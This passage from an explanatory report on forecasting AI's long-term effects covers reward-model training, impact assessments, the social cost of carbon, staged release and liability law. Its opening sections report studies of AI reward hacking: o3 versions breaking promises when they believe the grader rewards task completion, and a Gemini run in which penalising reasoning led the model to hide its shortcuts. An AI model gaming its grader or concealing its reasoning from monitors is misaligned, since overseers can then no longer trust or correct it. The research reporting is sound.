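The researchers found that larger scoring models with more training data imitated the true score better, which allowed more optimisation before the true score began to fall. They could also see the true score, so they knew when to stop. A developer optimising a tutor for its effects in 25 years would see only the predictions, and could not tell when the real effects had started to get worse.

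Testing a score in advance doesn't guarantee that it will stay safe either. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes a search through many reward functions for one that helped small simulated agents solve their tasks. When the experimenters then added an action that easily reset the agents' needs, learning collapsed, and the agents did worse than those rewarded only for the task. The search could not have selected against exploiting this action because it wasn't available at the time. The agents were very simple, but the same problem would arise for an impact predictor whenever a tutor found a way of answering that the predictor's developers hadn't seen.

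More capable models may come to optimize for the score itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, and the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

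| Version of o3 | Promise broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promise broken if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader would reward. This was one training run, and a released model would also have had safety training. But *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports a separate experiment in which a model also increasingly followed hints about reward over direct instructions as training went on. A wider range of training tasks may not help. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework predicting that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across all tasks, such as seeking reward.

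An impact predictor would be a grader of this kind. If it gave higher scores to replies that end with a reflective question, a tutor trained against it could learn to add one to every reply, including those that give away the answer. Højmark and colleagues point out that during training, a model that optimizes for the grader's score can be indistinguishable from one that optimizes for the intended goal. The two would behave differently only where the predictor is wrong, and nobody knows where its predictions of effects at age 35 are wrong.

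Penalising visible signs of a problem can hide it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. According to figures from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

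If the 26% reflects the number of shortcuts, then every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. The experiment was small and not part of any released model. Still, a developer that penalised an AI tutor for writing "the pupil will like this more if I just give the answer" might get a tutor that gives the answer anyway and no longer writes down why.

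### Flagging risks and maximising a score

Weak forecasts can still help decide which replies a person should review. Suppose 20 of a tutor's 1,000 typical replies are of a kind that does lasting harm, and a predictor flags 70% of those and 10% of the rest. It flags 14 harmful replies and 98 harmless ones. Reviewers then read 112 replies instead of 1,000, and one in eight is harmful instead of one in 50. Most flags are wrong, but checking a wrong one takes only a few minutes. Most of the six harmful replies the predictor misses would have gone unread without it too, as long as reviewers still read some unflagged replies.

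Reviewers can't predict effects 25 years ahead any better than the predictor can, so they can't confirm that a reply will do lasting harm. But they can notice that the reply did a pupil's homework, which is often enough to justify a change. The simulator by Sun and colleagues seems best suited to helping reviewers, since it can list affected groups they hadn't thought of, and they can discard chains of events that make no sense.

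This works only as long as the developer keeps the flags out of training. A tutor rewarded for avoiding flags may learn to avoid the wording that triggers them, much as Google's model stopped mentioning its shortcuts.

Training on a fixed set of rewritten answers, as Sun and colleagues did, carries a moderate risk. The model learns any mistakes the simulator makes consistently, but it can't keep trying new answers until it finds one the simulator overrates. A developer could reduce the risk further by having people read the rewritten answers before training and by testing the trained tutor in a short trial.

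Maximising a predicted long-term score requires far better forecasts. They must be right about the size of each effect as well as its direction, and stay right for replies unlike any the predictor has seen, because training will search for such replies. Language models have no record of accuracy on questions like these, and their forecasts in Freeciv were no better than a coin toss at the longest horizon. A developer could limit the damage by stopping training early, but would need another measure to decide when to stop. It could use pupils' results on exams taken without the tutor, but it would then have to trust those results more than the 25-year predictions it was training on.

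## Using impact estimates to decide on deployment

A government deciding whether to allow an AI tutor needs less from a forecast than the developer training it does, because the government only has to rank a few options, such as releasing, restricting or delaying the tutor. Canada makes government departments assess the impact of some AI systems before using them, and the European Union is introducing similar requirements. American regulators went much further with climate change. From 2008, they put a dollar value on damage extending centuries into the future.

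### Assessments that governments require

Since April 2019, Canadian federal departments have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use software to make or support decisions about people, such as who receives a benefit. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the current questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about how the department will manage the risk, worth up to 77. A system is assigned to one of four levels based on its risk points as a percentage of 169. Departments must meet stricter requirements for systems at higher levels, including more demanding peer review.

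| Level | Share of risk points | Impact | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none | The system may |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate | The system may |
| III | 51–75% | High | A human must |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high | A human must |

A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points has its risk points reduced by 15%. Suppose a system has 90 risk points, or 53%, which puts it at Level III, where a human has to make the final decision. It stays there with 61 mitigation points, but with 62 it drops to 76.5 risk points, or 45%, which is Level II, where that requirement no longer applies.

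A department that doesn't know the answer to a question has to choose the option with the fewest points, so ignorance about a risk makes a system look safer. This matters little for questions about what data a system uses, because somebody in the department can find out. But the department wouldn't know the answers to most questions about effects 25 years ahead, so the risk score would be low.

The questionnaire asks how long a decision lasts and whether anyone can reverse it, but doesn't specify how far ahead to forecast the effects. It also wouldn't apply to an AI tutor that only teaches, because the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers only systems used for administrative decisions and related assessments.

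The scores would be hard to check against later outcomes. "Level III" is not a forecast of a particular event, so it can't be given a Brier score. Researchers could check whether Level III systems led to more complaints or overturned decisions than Level I systems, but the Secretariat's guide doesn't include that comparison. The results would also be hard to interpret, because if the extra safeguards at Level III work, those systems might cause no more harm than the others, making accurate scores look useless. The scoring has also changed. An earlier version of the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, and the team in charge calls the assessment a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024).

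The EU's AI Act will require public bodies, and some private ones, to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use certain high-risk AI systems. The official text, the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, requires an organisation to describe how it will use the system, whom the system is likely to affect, the specific risks of harm to them, how humans will oversee it, and what happens if things go wrong. The assessment has no score, and the only period it has to mention is how long the organisation intends to use the system. An education ministry could therefore list "weaker reasoning" as a risk without estimating how likely it was or when it would appear.

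These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment published in July postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in education and employment, to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, lists 2 August 2028 as the start date for the rules on AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices. There are therefore no completed assessments under these rules to compare with later outcomes.

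The Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers whose models pose large-scale ("systemic") risks can choose to sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025). Signatories estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, such as a model helping somebody build a biological weapon. They can express the estimate as a word such as "moderate", or as a range of probabilities combined with a range of damage in euros. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer has to reduce it before going ahead, and if necessary hold back, restrict or recall the model.

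This process mostly covers the near term. Developers review their approach at least once a year, considering how they expect people to use their models over the next 12 months. They also estimate when one of their models will pass the next risk threshold.

The code calls for a safety margin that accounts for how accurate similar assessments have been, but that accuracy takes a long time to establish for rare harms. Suppose a developer estimates that each of ten models has a 1% chance of causing a disaster within a year, and none does. The chance of that outcome would be 90% if the estimates were right and 60% if the true risk were 5% per model, so it would be only weak evidence that the estimates were right. The developer also has a reason to set the estimates low, because it writes the assessment and wants to release the model.

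### The social cost of carbon

American regulators have far more experience of putting a figure on effects decades away. The social cost of carbon is an estimate of the damage done by emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. At a Brookings (2023) event, the economist Brian Prest described it as the present value of all the later effects of that ton. It is an impact forecast, because it compares a simulated world that has the extra ton with one that doesn't. The calculation has four steps:

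1. Project population, economic growth and emissions, as far ahead as 2300 in the latest official version.
2. Use a climate model to calculate how much the extra ton changes the climate in each later year.
3. Use a damage function, a formula that turns those changes into money, to estimate losses such as ruined crops and flooded houses.
4. Discount each year's damage and add up the results.

If D₁, D₂ and so on are the extra damage in each year and r is the discount rate, then

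social cost = D₁/(1 + r) + D₂/(1 + r)² + D₃/(1 + r)³ + …

The table shows official US values for a ton emitted in 2030. They come from the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025), except for the value at 2%, which is from Cost of Carbon.

| Published | Discount rate | Damage per ton |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2.5% | $50 (in 2007 dollars) |
| 2021 | 2.5% | $89 (in 2020 dollars) |
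| 2023 | 2.5% | $140 (in 2020 dollars) |
| 2023 | 2% | $230 (in 2020 dollars) |
| 2023 | 1.5% | $380 (in 2020 dollars) |

Part of the rise from $50 to $89 is inflation. Most of the rest came from newer versions of the economic models, which the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases (2023) adopted in 2013. The first Trump administration used much lower figures, and a 2019 rule on power stations valued the damage from a ton of emissions at between $1 and $8. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) kept similar models but counted only damage inside the United States, and discounted it at 3% and 7%.

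The social cost of carbon rose in 2023 because the EPA both updated its inputs and lowered the discount rate. With the rate held at 2.5%, replacing the damage functions and other inputs raised the value by 57%, from $89 to $140. Lowering the rate to 2% raised it another 64%, to $230. This split is rough because the agency also revised its method of discounting. Discounting contributed more to the change in the headline figure than this split suggests, because the central rate had previously been 3%. For a ton emitted in 2020, the headline figure rose from $51 to $190, according to the EPA (2024).

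The EPA cut its projection of total emissions by more than two-thirds, yet its climate damage figures more than tripled. This isn't a contradiction, because the agency also changed its damage functions and discount rate. National Review's *How Does One-Third the CO2 Emissions Cause Three Times the Climate Damage?* (2023) fairly criticizes the EPA's report for not showing how much each factor contributed.

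The damage functions are still disputed. The Heritage Foundation (2025), a conservative think tank, calls them arbitrary. In *Updated Estimates of the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases*, Resources for the Future praises the EPA for using several largely independent lines of evidence, though the institute helped produce one of them. The EPA says many kinds of damage are still missing, which would make the figure too low. Nobody can settle the dispute by checking the forecasts against outcomes, because most of the damage lies in the future.

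The choice of discount rate can matter more than a large error in the forecast. Suppose an AI system will cause $1 billion of harm in 50 years. At 2%, the harm counts today as

1,000 million ÷ 1.02^50 ≈ 372 million

and at 7% it counts as about 34 million. A safeguard that costs 100 million now and prevents the harm is a bargain at 2% and a waste of money at 7%. The break-even rate is about 4.7%. For the forecast to change the decision at 2%, the expected harm would have to fall from 1 billion to below 269 million. With harm only five years away, the two rates give 906 million and 713 million, and the safeguard is worth buying at either.

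In May 2025, the White House stopped maintaining a single official figure for the cost of emissions. *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025) tells agencies not to put a price on emissions, even where courts require them to quantify emissions in tons, because the uncertainties are "too great". One uncertainty it lists is whether emissions are changing the climate at all, although the scientific evidence that they are is overwhelming. It also lists population, technology, economic growth in every country and the right discount rate. These uncertainties do weaken the estimates, and they would also weaken a long-term score for an AI system.

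An agency that drops the figure still needs one, however, because its calculations treat damage without a price as zero. The journalist Lisa Friedman reported that the economist Michael Greenstone, an early advocate of the figure, said "feelings, not facts" would now guide policy.

A "social cost of an AI tutor" would be much less reliable than the social cost of carbon. Climate scientists can use physics to estimate reasonably well how much a ton of carbon dioxide warms the planet, but no comparable model connects a tutor's replies to how students reason as adults. Whoever scores a tutor could still publish their inputs, as agencies did for carbon. Publishing them let outsiders see that the gap between estimates of $1 and $89 came largely from choices about whose losses to count and how heavily to discount future losses, and argue about those choices directly.

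### What happened after earlier rules

Regulators also forecast the costs and benefits of ordinary rules, and researchers have checked some of these forecasts. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared official forecasts for 28 rules, mostly American ones on pollution and workplace safety, with later studies. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for three. They did better on the cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution. The two main American agencies overestimated unit costs about as often as they underestimated them.

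The estimates of total cost were too high largely because the rules changed less than regulators expected. Suppose a ministry expects a safeguard for AI tutors to cost 1,000 in each of 10,000 schools, but only 6,000 schools install it. The total cost is 6 million instead of 10 million, but the benefits are probably about 40% smaller too.

In *Validating Regulatory Analysis* (2005), the White House's Office of Management and Budget compared forecast ratios of benefits to costs with later estimates for 47 rules. The forecast was within 25% of the later estimate for 11 rules, too high for 22 and too low for 14. Errors of this size don't always matter. A rule with a forecast ratio of 5 is still worthwhile if the true ratio is 2, but a similar error for a rule with a forecast ratio of 1.2 could mean that its costs exceed its benefits.

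These checks cover only rules that somebody chose to study again, and the later figures also depend on estimates of what would have happened without the rule. The checks mostly concern familiar technologies over several years, and forecasts of an AI system's effects over decades are unlikely to be more accurate.

### The dispute over probabilities of catastrophe

Human extinction is the most extreme effect anyone has tried to forecast for AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should ignore estimates of its probability. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small ones, because physics connects the two, but AI has no comparable theory.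 Forecasters are left with personal judgment, and in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the estimates of a fairly worried AI expert and a fairly unworried superforecaster differed by a factor of at least 100.

Track records can't show whose judgment to trust, they argue, because exaggerating a tiny risk hardly affects a forecaster's score. If an event has a true chance of 1 in 1,000 and a forecaster says 1%, their expected Brier score is worse by only

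(0.01 − 0.001)² ≈ 0.00008

Narayanan and Kapoor compare a hypothetical perfect forecaster with one who is identical except for never giving a probability below 1%. They calculate that telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score.

They also suspect that the estimates are too high, since people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it. Finally, they think a government that limits people's freedom should give them reasons they could accept. For example, if it bans companies from releasing a model's weights publicly, it should be able to justify the ban with more than an expert's guess.

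Some of this applies to the AI tutor, which also has no close precedent. But a decline in reasoning is not a one-in-a-million event, so with enough time forecasters could build a meaningful track record on similar questions. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves see a role for forecasts of AI's economic effects and of its progress on realistic tasks.

Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that the critics have probabilities in mind too, even if they don't state them. Suppose delaying the tutor by a year costs pupils 20 million in lost learning, but would prevent 500 million of harm if the tutor turns out to be dangerous. The delay is then worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 20 ÷ 500 = 4%, and a ministry that releases the tutor without delay is acting as though the chance were lower. This is a good reason to work out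 the threshold, but it doesn't show that anyone can tell whether the true risk is above or below 4%.

Hickman also argues that governments have to divide their efforts between asteroids, climate change and AI, and that even speculative estimates can help them do so. Whether the estimates help depends on how far apart the risks are. If every estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, a risk estimated at 10% would still rank above one estimated at 1 in 100,000, but a risk estimated at 3% might be smaller than one estimated at 1%.

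Published probabilities can also show when opinion is changing. Metaculus forecasters put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion. At the time, newspapers were printing confident predictions that there would be no war. This supports publishing forecasts, but those forecasters had new evidence every day about an event that was close. People forecasting adult reasoning in 2050 would have much less new evidence to use.

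Waiting for better evidence is itself a bet that any harm will be small, or slow enough to correct. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made the related point that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how the two can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the danger. They answer in a footnote that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit freedom. This is a political principle that no forecast can establish, and it is easier to accept when people can undo the mistake.

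Another reader argued that even accurate probabilities would not be enough to decide whether to pause AI development. A 10% chance of catastrophe is a state forecast, but a government making that decision needs an impact forecast, such as whether a pause would lower the 10% to 5% or raise it to 15%.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes reporting how much is unknown alongside the estimate. Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. You might estimate the probability of rolling a star at 1/3, based on those three sides. But the die could have as few as one star or as many as four, so the probability could be as low as 1/6, which Lohn calls the belief, or as high as 4/6, the plausibility. The gap between the two measures how much you don't know.

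Two experts who both put the chance of catastrophe at 25% can therefore mean very different things. One may have strong evidence, with 25% of it pointing to catastrophe and 75% against. The other may have almost none, with 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% unknown. More research would be much more useful in the second case. But a ministry that learns that harm has a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7% still has to decide how cautious to be about the range between them.

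### Deciding without a reliable forecast

Waiting has another drawback, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows its effects well enough to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This is known as Collingridge's dilemma. The education ministry could cancel the AI tutor cheaply in its first year. After 15 years, it might have trained fewer teachers and rewritten the curriculum around the tutor, and it would only be starting to learn how the first pupils had turned out.

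One response is to test a plan against several possible futures without saying how likely each one is. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British officials five futures for this purpose and describes them as "not predictions". They include "Slow Burn", in which AI progress slows and causes less disruption than expected, and "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental tasks and many people lose their jobs. Suppose the ministry is about to sign a ten-year, fixed-price contract for its tutor. It might soon be overpaying in "Open Frontier", where freely available models spread widely, so it could add an early-exit clause.

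People have to choose which futures the test covers. For the first edition, officials picked five major uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. They removed the implausible ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the final five. The test therefore omits any danger that nobody thought of or that the experts voted out. The scenarios also stop at 2030, when today's six-year-olds will be about ten, so the test doesn't cover later effects.

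Robust decision-making takes the idea further. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Lempert, Popper and Bankes of the RAND Corporation describe using computers to run a plan through a very large number of possible futures, find those in which it fails, and revise it so that it does acceptably well in most futures. A simple way to compare plans is by regret, which is how much worse a plan does than the best plan for the future that occurs. The figures below are invented benefits in millions.

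| Plan | Tutor helps | Tutor has no effect | Tutor harms | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All schools now | +100 | −10 | −150 | 150 |
| A fifth of schools first | +70 | −5 | −30 | 30 |
| No tutor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Suppose a ministry can put an AI tutor in every school, start with a fifth of schools, or not use it. The regret of a plan is how much worse it turns out than the best plan would have. If the tutor helps, not using it has a regret of 100, because the ministry could have gained 100. If the tutor does harm, putting it in every school has a regret of 150. Starting with a fifth of schools is never the best plan in hindsight, but its regret never exceeds 30. If the tutor must either help or harm, putting it in every school is better on average than starting with a fifth only when the chance that it helps is above 80%. To choose between those two plans, the ministry therefore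 needs to know only whether the chance is above 80%, not its exact value.

Minimizing the largest regret still requires the other numbers in the table, and the answer can depend on which futures are listed. If we add a future in which even the small rollout loses 200, perhaps because parents everywhere buy the tutor once some schools have it, the small rollout's largest regret becomes 200 and having no tutor becomes the safest plan. The method also gives an extremely unlikely future as much influence as a probable one, so somebody has to make a rough judgment of probability to decide which futures are too far-fetched to include.

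Staged release replaces some forecasting with observation. The EU's code of practice lists it as an example of a safety measure, and suggests that developers might start with approved users and widen access as monitoring results come in. The ministry could give the tutor to 1% of schools, then 10%, then all of them, and stop if pupils' scores on an exam taken without the tutor fall by more than 0.1 standard deviations compared with other schools. It should set this rule in advance, because officials who have already spent the money will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

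A stopping rule can also trigger when there is no real harm. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the ministry makes ten independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. A stricter threshold would reduce that chance but miss more real harm.

The main weakness of staged release is that it catches only harm that appears before the next stage. If each stage lasts a year and the damage takes six years to show, every school will have the tutor before anyone notices. Making each stage last six years would solve this, but most pupils would then wait 12 years for a tutor that may be good for them.

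Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are easy to correct. The ministry could sign short contracts, keep training teachers and store pupils' work in a format that other tutors can read. If this flexibility costs 50 million and would save 200 million on withdrawal, it is worth buying when the chance of withdrawal is above 25%. Officials would still have to forecast that chance, but they can base it on how often past school technology projects ended early.

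Contract terms cannot undo the effects on a pupil of six years with a harmful AI tutor, or of six years without a helpful one. For effects like these, the ministry's best option may be a long trial in randomly chosen schools, even if it delays the national rollout. A 25-year forecast could help the ministry design the trial even if its estimates of effect size are inaccurate. For example, if the forecast includes weaker independent reasoning as a possible harm, the ministry can start testing for it in the first year.

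## Using impact estimates to assign liability

Suppose the education ministry puts the AI tutor in every school, and some former pupils later sue the developer for harming them. Each pupil would have to show that the tutor caused an injury she has already suffered, so the court would need attribution. Some lawyers and campaigners also want courts to act on risk alone, by charging or stopping a company whose system could cause a disaster, which would require a forecast.

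### More likely than not

When a hazard such as asbestos harms people, courts often split causation into two parts, according to *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* (Callahan and Mankin, 2025). General causation means the hazard can cause this type of illness. Specific causation means it caused this particular person's illness, and in some jurisdictions the claimant only has to show that this is more likely than not.

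Studies of large groups can help with specific causation if they measure how much the exposure raises the risk. If it multiplies the risk by R, the share of exposed people's cases that are due to the exposure is

attributable share = (R − 1) ÷ R

Suppose 1,000 of every 100,000 pupils would develop an anxiety disorder without the tutor, and each case causes $100,000 of harm. The table shows what the developer would owe for 100,000 pupils who used the tutor if the courts had no other evidence about individual pupils.

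| | R = 1.5 | R = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases among users | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| Cases due to the tutor | 500 (33%) | 1,500 (60%) |
| Harm due to the tutor | $50 million | $150 million |
| Developer pays if claimants must pass 50% | nothing | $250 million |
| Developer pays each claimant the attributable share | $50 million | $150 million |

Claimants win only when R is above 2, because only then did the tutor probably cause any given case. Every claimant therefore loses at an R of 1.5, and every claimant wins at 2.5, including the 1,000 who would have fallen ill anyway.

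The formula assumes that the study compared similar pupils and that the tutor prevents no cases. Suppose the tutor prevents 300 of the original 1,000 cases and causes 800 new ones. The total is still 1,500, so R is still 1.5, but the tutor caused 53% of the cases and the claimants should win. The formula also treats every claimant as average. A pupil who used the tutor for five hours a day and had no family history of anxiety has a better case than the average claimant.

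Many of AI's slow effects would probably fall below the line, because the outcomes are common and have many other causes. Some would never reach a court. If the tutor costs each of a million pupils $2,000 in lost earnings, the total loss is $2 billion, but nobody will spend $50,000 on lawyers and experts to recover $2,000. Pupils could share the costs by suing as a group, though a court may not allow this if the tutor helped some of them and harmed others.

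### Market share and proportional recovery

Sometimes people know which product harmed them but not which company made it. From the 1940s to 1971, American doctors prescribed the drug DES to pregnant women to prevent miscarriages, and some of the women's daughters later developed a rare cancer. Many companies had sold DES, and few daughters could find out whose pills their mothers had taken. In Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980), the California Supreme Court ruled that each company should pay a share of the damages equal to its share of the market, unless it could prove that it hadn't made the pills in question.

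The same rule could help a pupil who used one of several AI tutors and no longer knows which, but only if the tutors were about equally dangerous. DES pills were interchangeable, but some tutors may give away answers while others don't. Market share also doesn't prove that the product caused the harm. The daughters could show that fairly easily because their cancer was extremely rare in young women who had not been exposed to DES, which makes R very large. Poor reasoning at 35 is much too common for the same argument to work. Some jurisdictions have also limited the use of market-share liability, as Callahan and Mankin point out.

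Proportional recovery deals with doubt about causation itself by paying each claimant the attributable share of the loss, as in the last row of the table. Some American courts allow something similar when a doctor's mistake reduces a patient's chance of survival. In Matsuyama v. Birnbaum (Massachusetts, 2008), a patient with stomach cancer had lost a 37.5% chance of surviving, and the court upheld damages of 37.5% of the full amount. Under a strict more-likely-than-not test, his family would have received nothing.

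With proportional recovery, the tutor's developer pays the right total if the estimate of R is correct, but when R is 1.5, two-thirds of the money goes to people the tutor didn't harm. If anxious pupils were already more likely to use the tutor, the true R might be 1.2, and the developer's fair share of the damages would be 17% instead of 33%.

### Time limits

A former pupil who can prove causation may still be too late to sue. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), its revised Product Liability Directive, applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and covers software, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Claimants have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. They must also sue within 10 years of the product going on the market, or within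 25 years if an injury appeared too late for them to meet the 10-year deadline.

Suppose a six-year-old starts using a tutor in 2027, the year it goes on sale. The 10-year deadline passes when she is 16 and the 25-year one when she is 31. If she learns at 35 that the tutor harmed her, she has no claim under the directive. Both deadlines restart if the developer substantially modifies the tutor, so a major change in 2033 would give her until 2058 to sue over the modified version. Unless product safety rules set their own threshold, a modification is substantial only if it increases or changes the danger and alters the product in a way that the developer's first risk assessment didn't foresee. Most routine updates to a tutor would probably not qualify.

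The directive also leaves out much of the harm that worries the ministry. It covers death, personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Personal injury includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health", so an anxiety disorder would count, along with any earnings lost because of it. Scoring 3 points lower on a reasoning test probably would not count, nor would lower earnings without an injury. Claimants could still try other claims under national law.

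The rules on evidence are more helpful to claimants. Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but once a claim looks plausible, a court can order the developer to hand over relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the developer then has to disprove it. These rules could help a pupil who can't inspect the versions of the tutor she used. They don't make up for the lack of a 25-year study, though, and the directive doesn't define "likely" as a percentage.

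Developers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. For most products, that could excuse a harm that takes decades to appear. Under European Union law, the relevant knowledge includes anything discovered while the manufacturer still controls the product, and being able to send updates counts as control. A developer still updating its tutor in 2035 would have to take account of a study published in 2032. The defence gives developers a reason to hope that nobody runs such a study, though individual countries can remove the defence for particular types of product.

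### The social media trials

American courts have begun to deal with delayed harm from digital products in lawsuits over social media. *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026) reports that more than 3,000 cases are before a court in Los Angeles and a similar number are grouped in federal court. American law protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the plaintiffs blame design features such as endless feeds and autoplaying videos.

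*Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases* (2025) reports that the Los Angeles judge, Carolyn Kuhl, let ten of the plaintiffs' experts testify. Kuhl found that many of the studies the experts relied on were correlational. Researchers still dispute what these studies show, so the ruling left juries to decide how much the studies prove.

K.G.M., a woman aged 20, brought the first of the Los Angeles cases to reach a jury. She blamed a childhood addiction to social media for making her mental health worse. In March 2026, the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

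A substantial factor doesn't have to be the only cause, as a lawyers' analysis from Thomson Reuters (2026) explains. On the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026), the jury could answer only "yes" or "no" to whether Meta's negligence was such a factor, so it didn't have to estimate R, or how K.G.M. would have fared without Instagram. The jury could also weigh evidence about her own life, which studies of averages don't contain.

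Companies can use that kind of evidence too. In April, Kuhl refused to exclude evidence of other possible causes, such as sexual assault, from later cases, according to Daily Journal's *Alternative cause evidence allowed in social media addiction trial* (2026). Meta maintains that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). In June, Kuhl rejected the companies' requests to overturn the verdict. She found substantial evidence that the design features had harmed K.G.M. regardless of the content she saw, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. Meta and YouTube appealed in July.

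Most of the later cases have ended in settlements. Snap and Meta settled with two teenagers in the autumn, just as their trial was starting, and TikTok and YouTube had done so weeks earlier. The court had picked these as test cases to show how often plaintiffs win and how much a claim is worth. The law professor Eric Goldman told Bansal that settling them defeats the purpose because it removes the cases meant to serve as a sample.

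States have won larger sums. A New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta the day before the K.G.M. verdict. In August, Meta agreed to pay about $17 billion and add child-safety measures to end a trial over claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). These figures are poor estimates of the harm. A company may settle a case it expects to win because it fears one enormous verdict. Gregory Dickinson, another law professor, thinks this is happening.

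The trials show that a person can win without precise estimates of average effects. But K.G.M. was 20, and the companies she sued still ran the products she had used as a child. A 35-year-old suing over an AI tutor she used at seven would have to rely on older memories and records, and the developer might have closed.

### What climate science can do that AI research can't

In climate cases, researchers can now estimate how much damage a single company's emissions have done. Callahan and Mankin run a simple climate model more than 1,000 times, both with all emissions and without those linked to one company. They use the difference in global temperature to estimate how much hotter each region's five hottest days became, then use past economic data to estimate how much the extra heat reduced income.

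By this method, Chevron's emissions account for about 0.025°C of the more than 1°C of warming by 2020. They very likely caused between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion of heat-related losses from 1991 to 2020. The top of that range is more than four times the bottom. Callahan and Mankin conclude that science is no longer an obstacle to bringing climate liability claims.

The estimate does not settle Chevron's liability. It includes emissions from customers who burned Chevron's fuel, and a court may not hold the company responsible for those. It also measures the effect of removing Chevron's emissions from the air while keeping the rest of the oil trade fixed, although other companies would probably have sold some of that oil if Chevron had never existed. As of May 2025, no climate lawsuit anywhere had led to liability damages, according to Insurance Journal's *Scientists Tally Oil Majors’ Climate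 Damage With Eye to Legal Liability* (2025).

Nobody can estimate an AI developer's share of long-term harm the way researchers estimate a company's share of climate damage. A ton of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally whoever emits it, so researchers can add up a company's contribution from its sales. They can't do this with hours of chatbot use, because the effect of an hour can vary between chatbots and even between versions of the same chatbot. They also have no model that predicts how chatbot use affects a child's reasoning, as climate models predict how emissions affect temperature. Economists can study the effect of heat thousands of times because hot years recur in every region, but the first generation to grow up with AI tutors provides only one case.

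### Paying for a disaster that didn't happen

Lawsuits over past harm give companies too little financial reason to prevent a catastrophe. A company that causes $1 trillion of damage will go bankrupt long before it pays for all of it, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes to make companies pay for the risk of catastrophe earlier, when a system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse.

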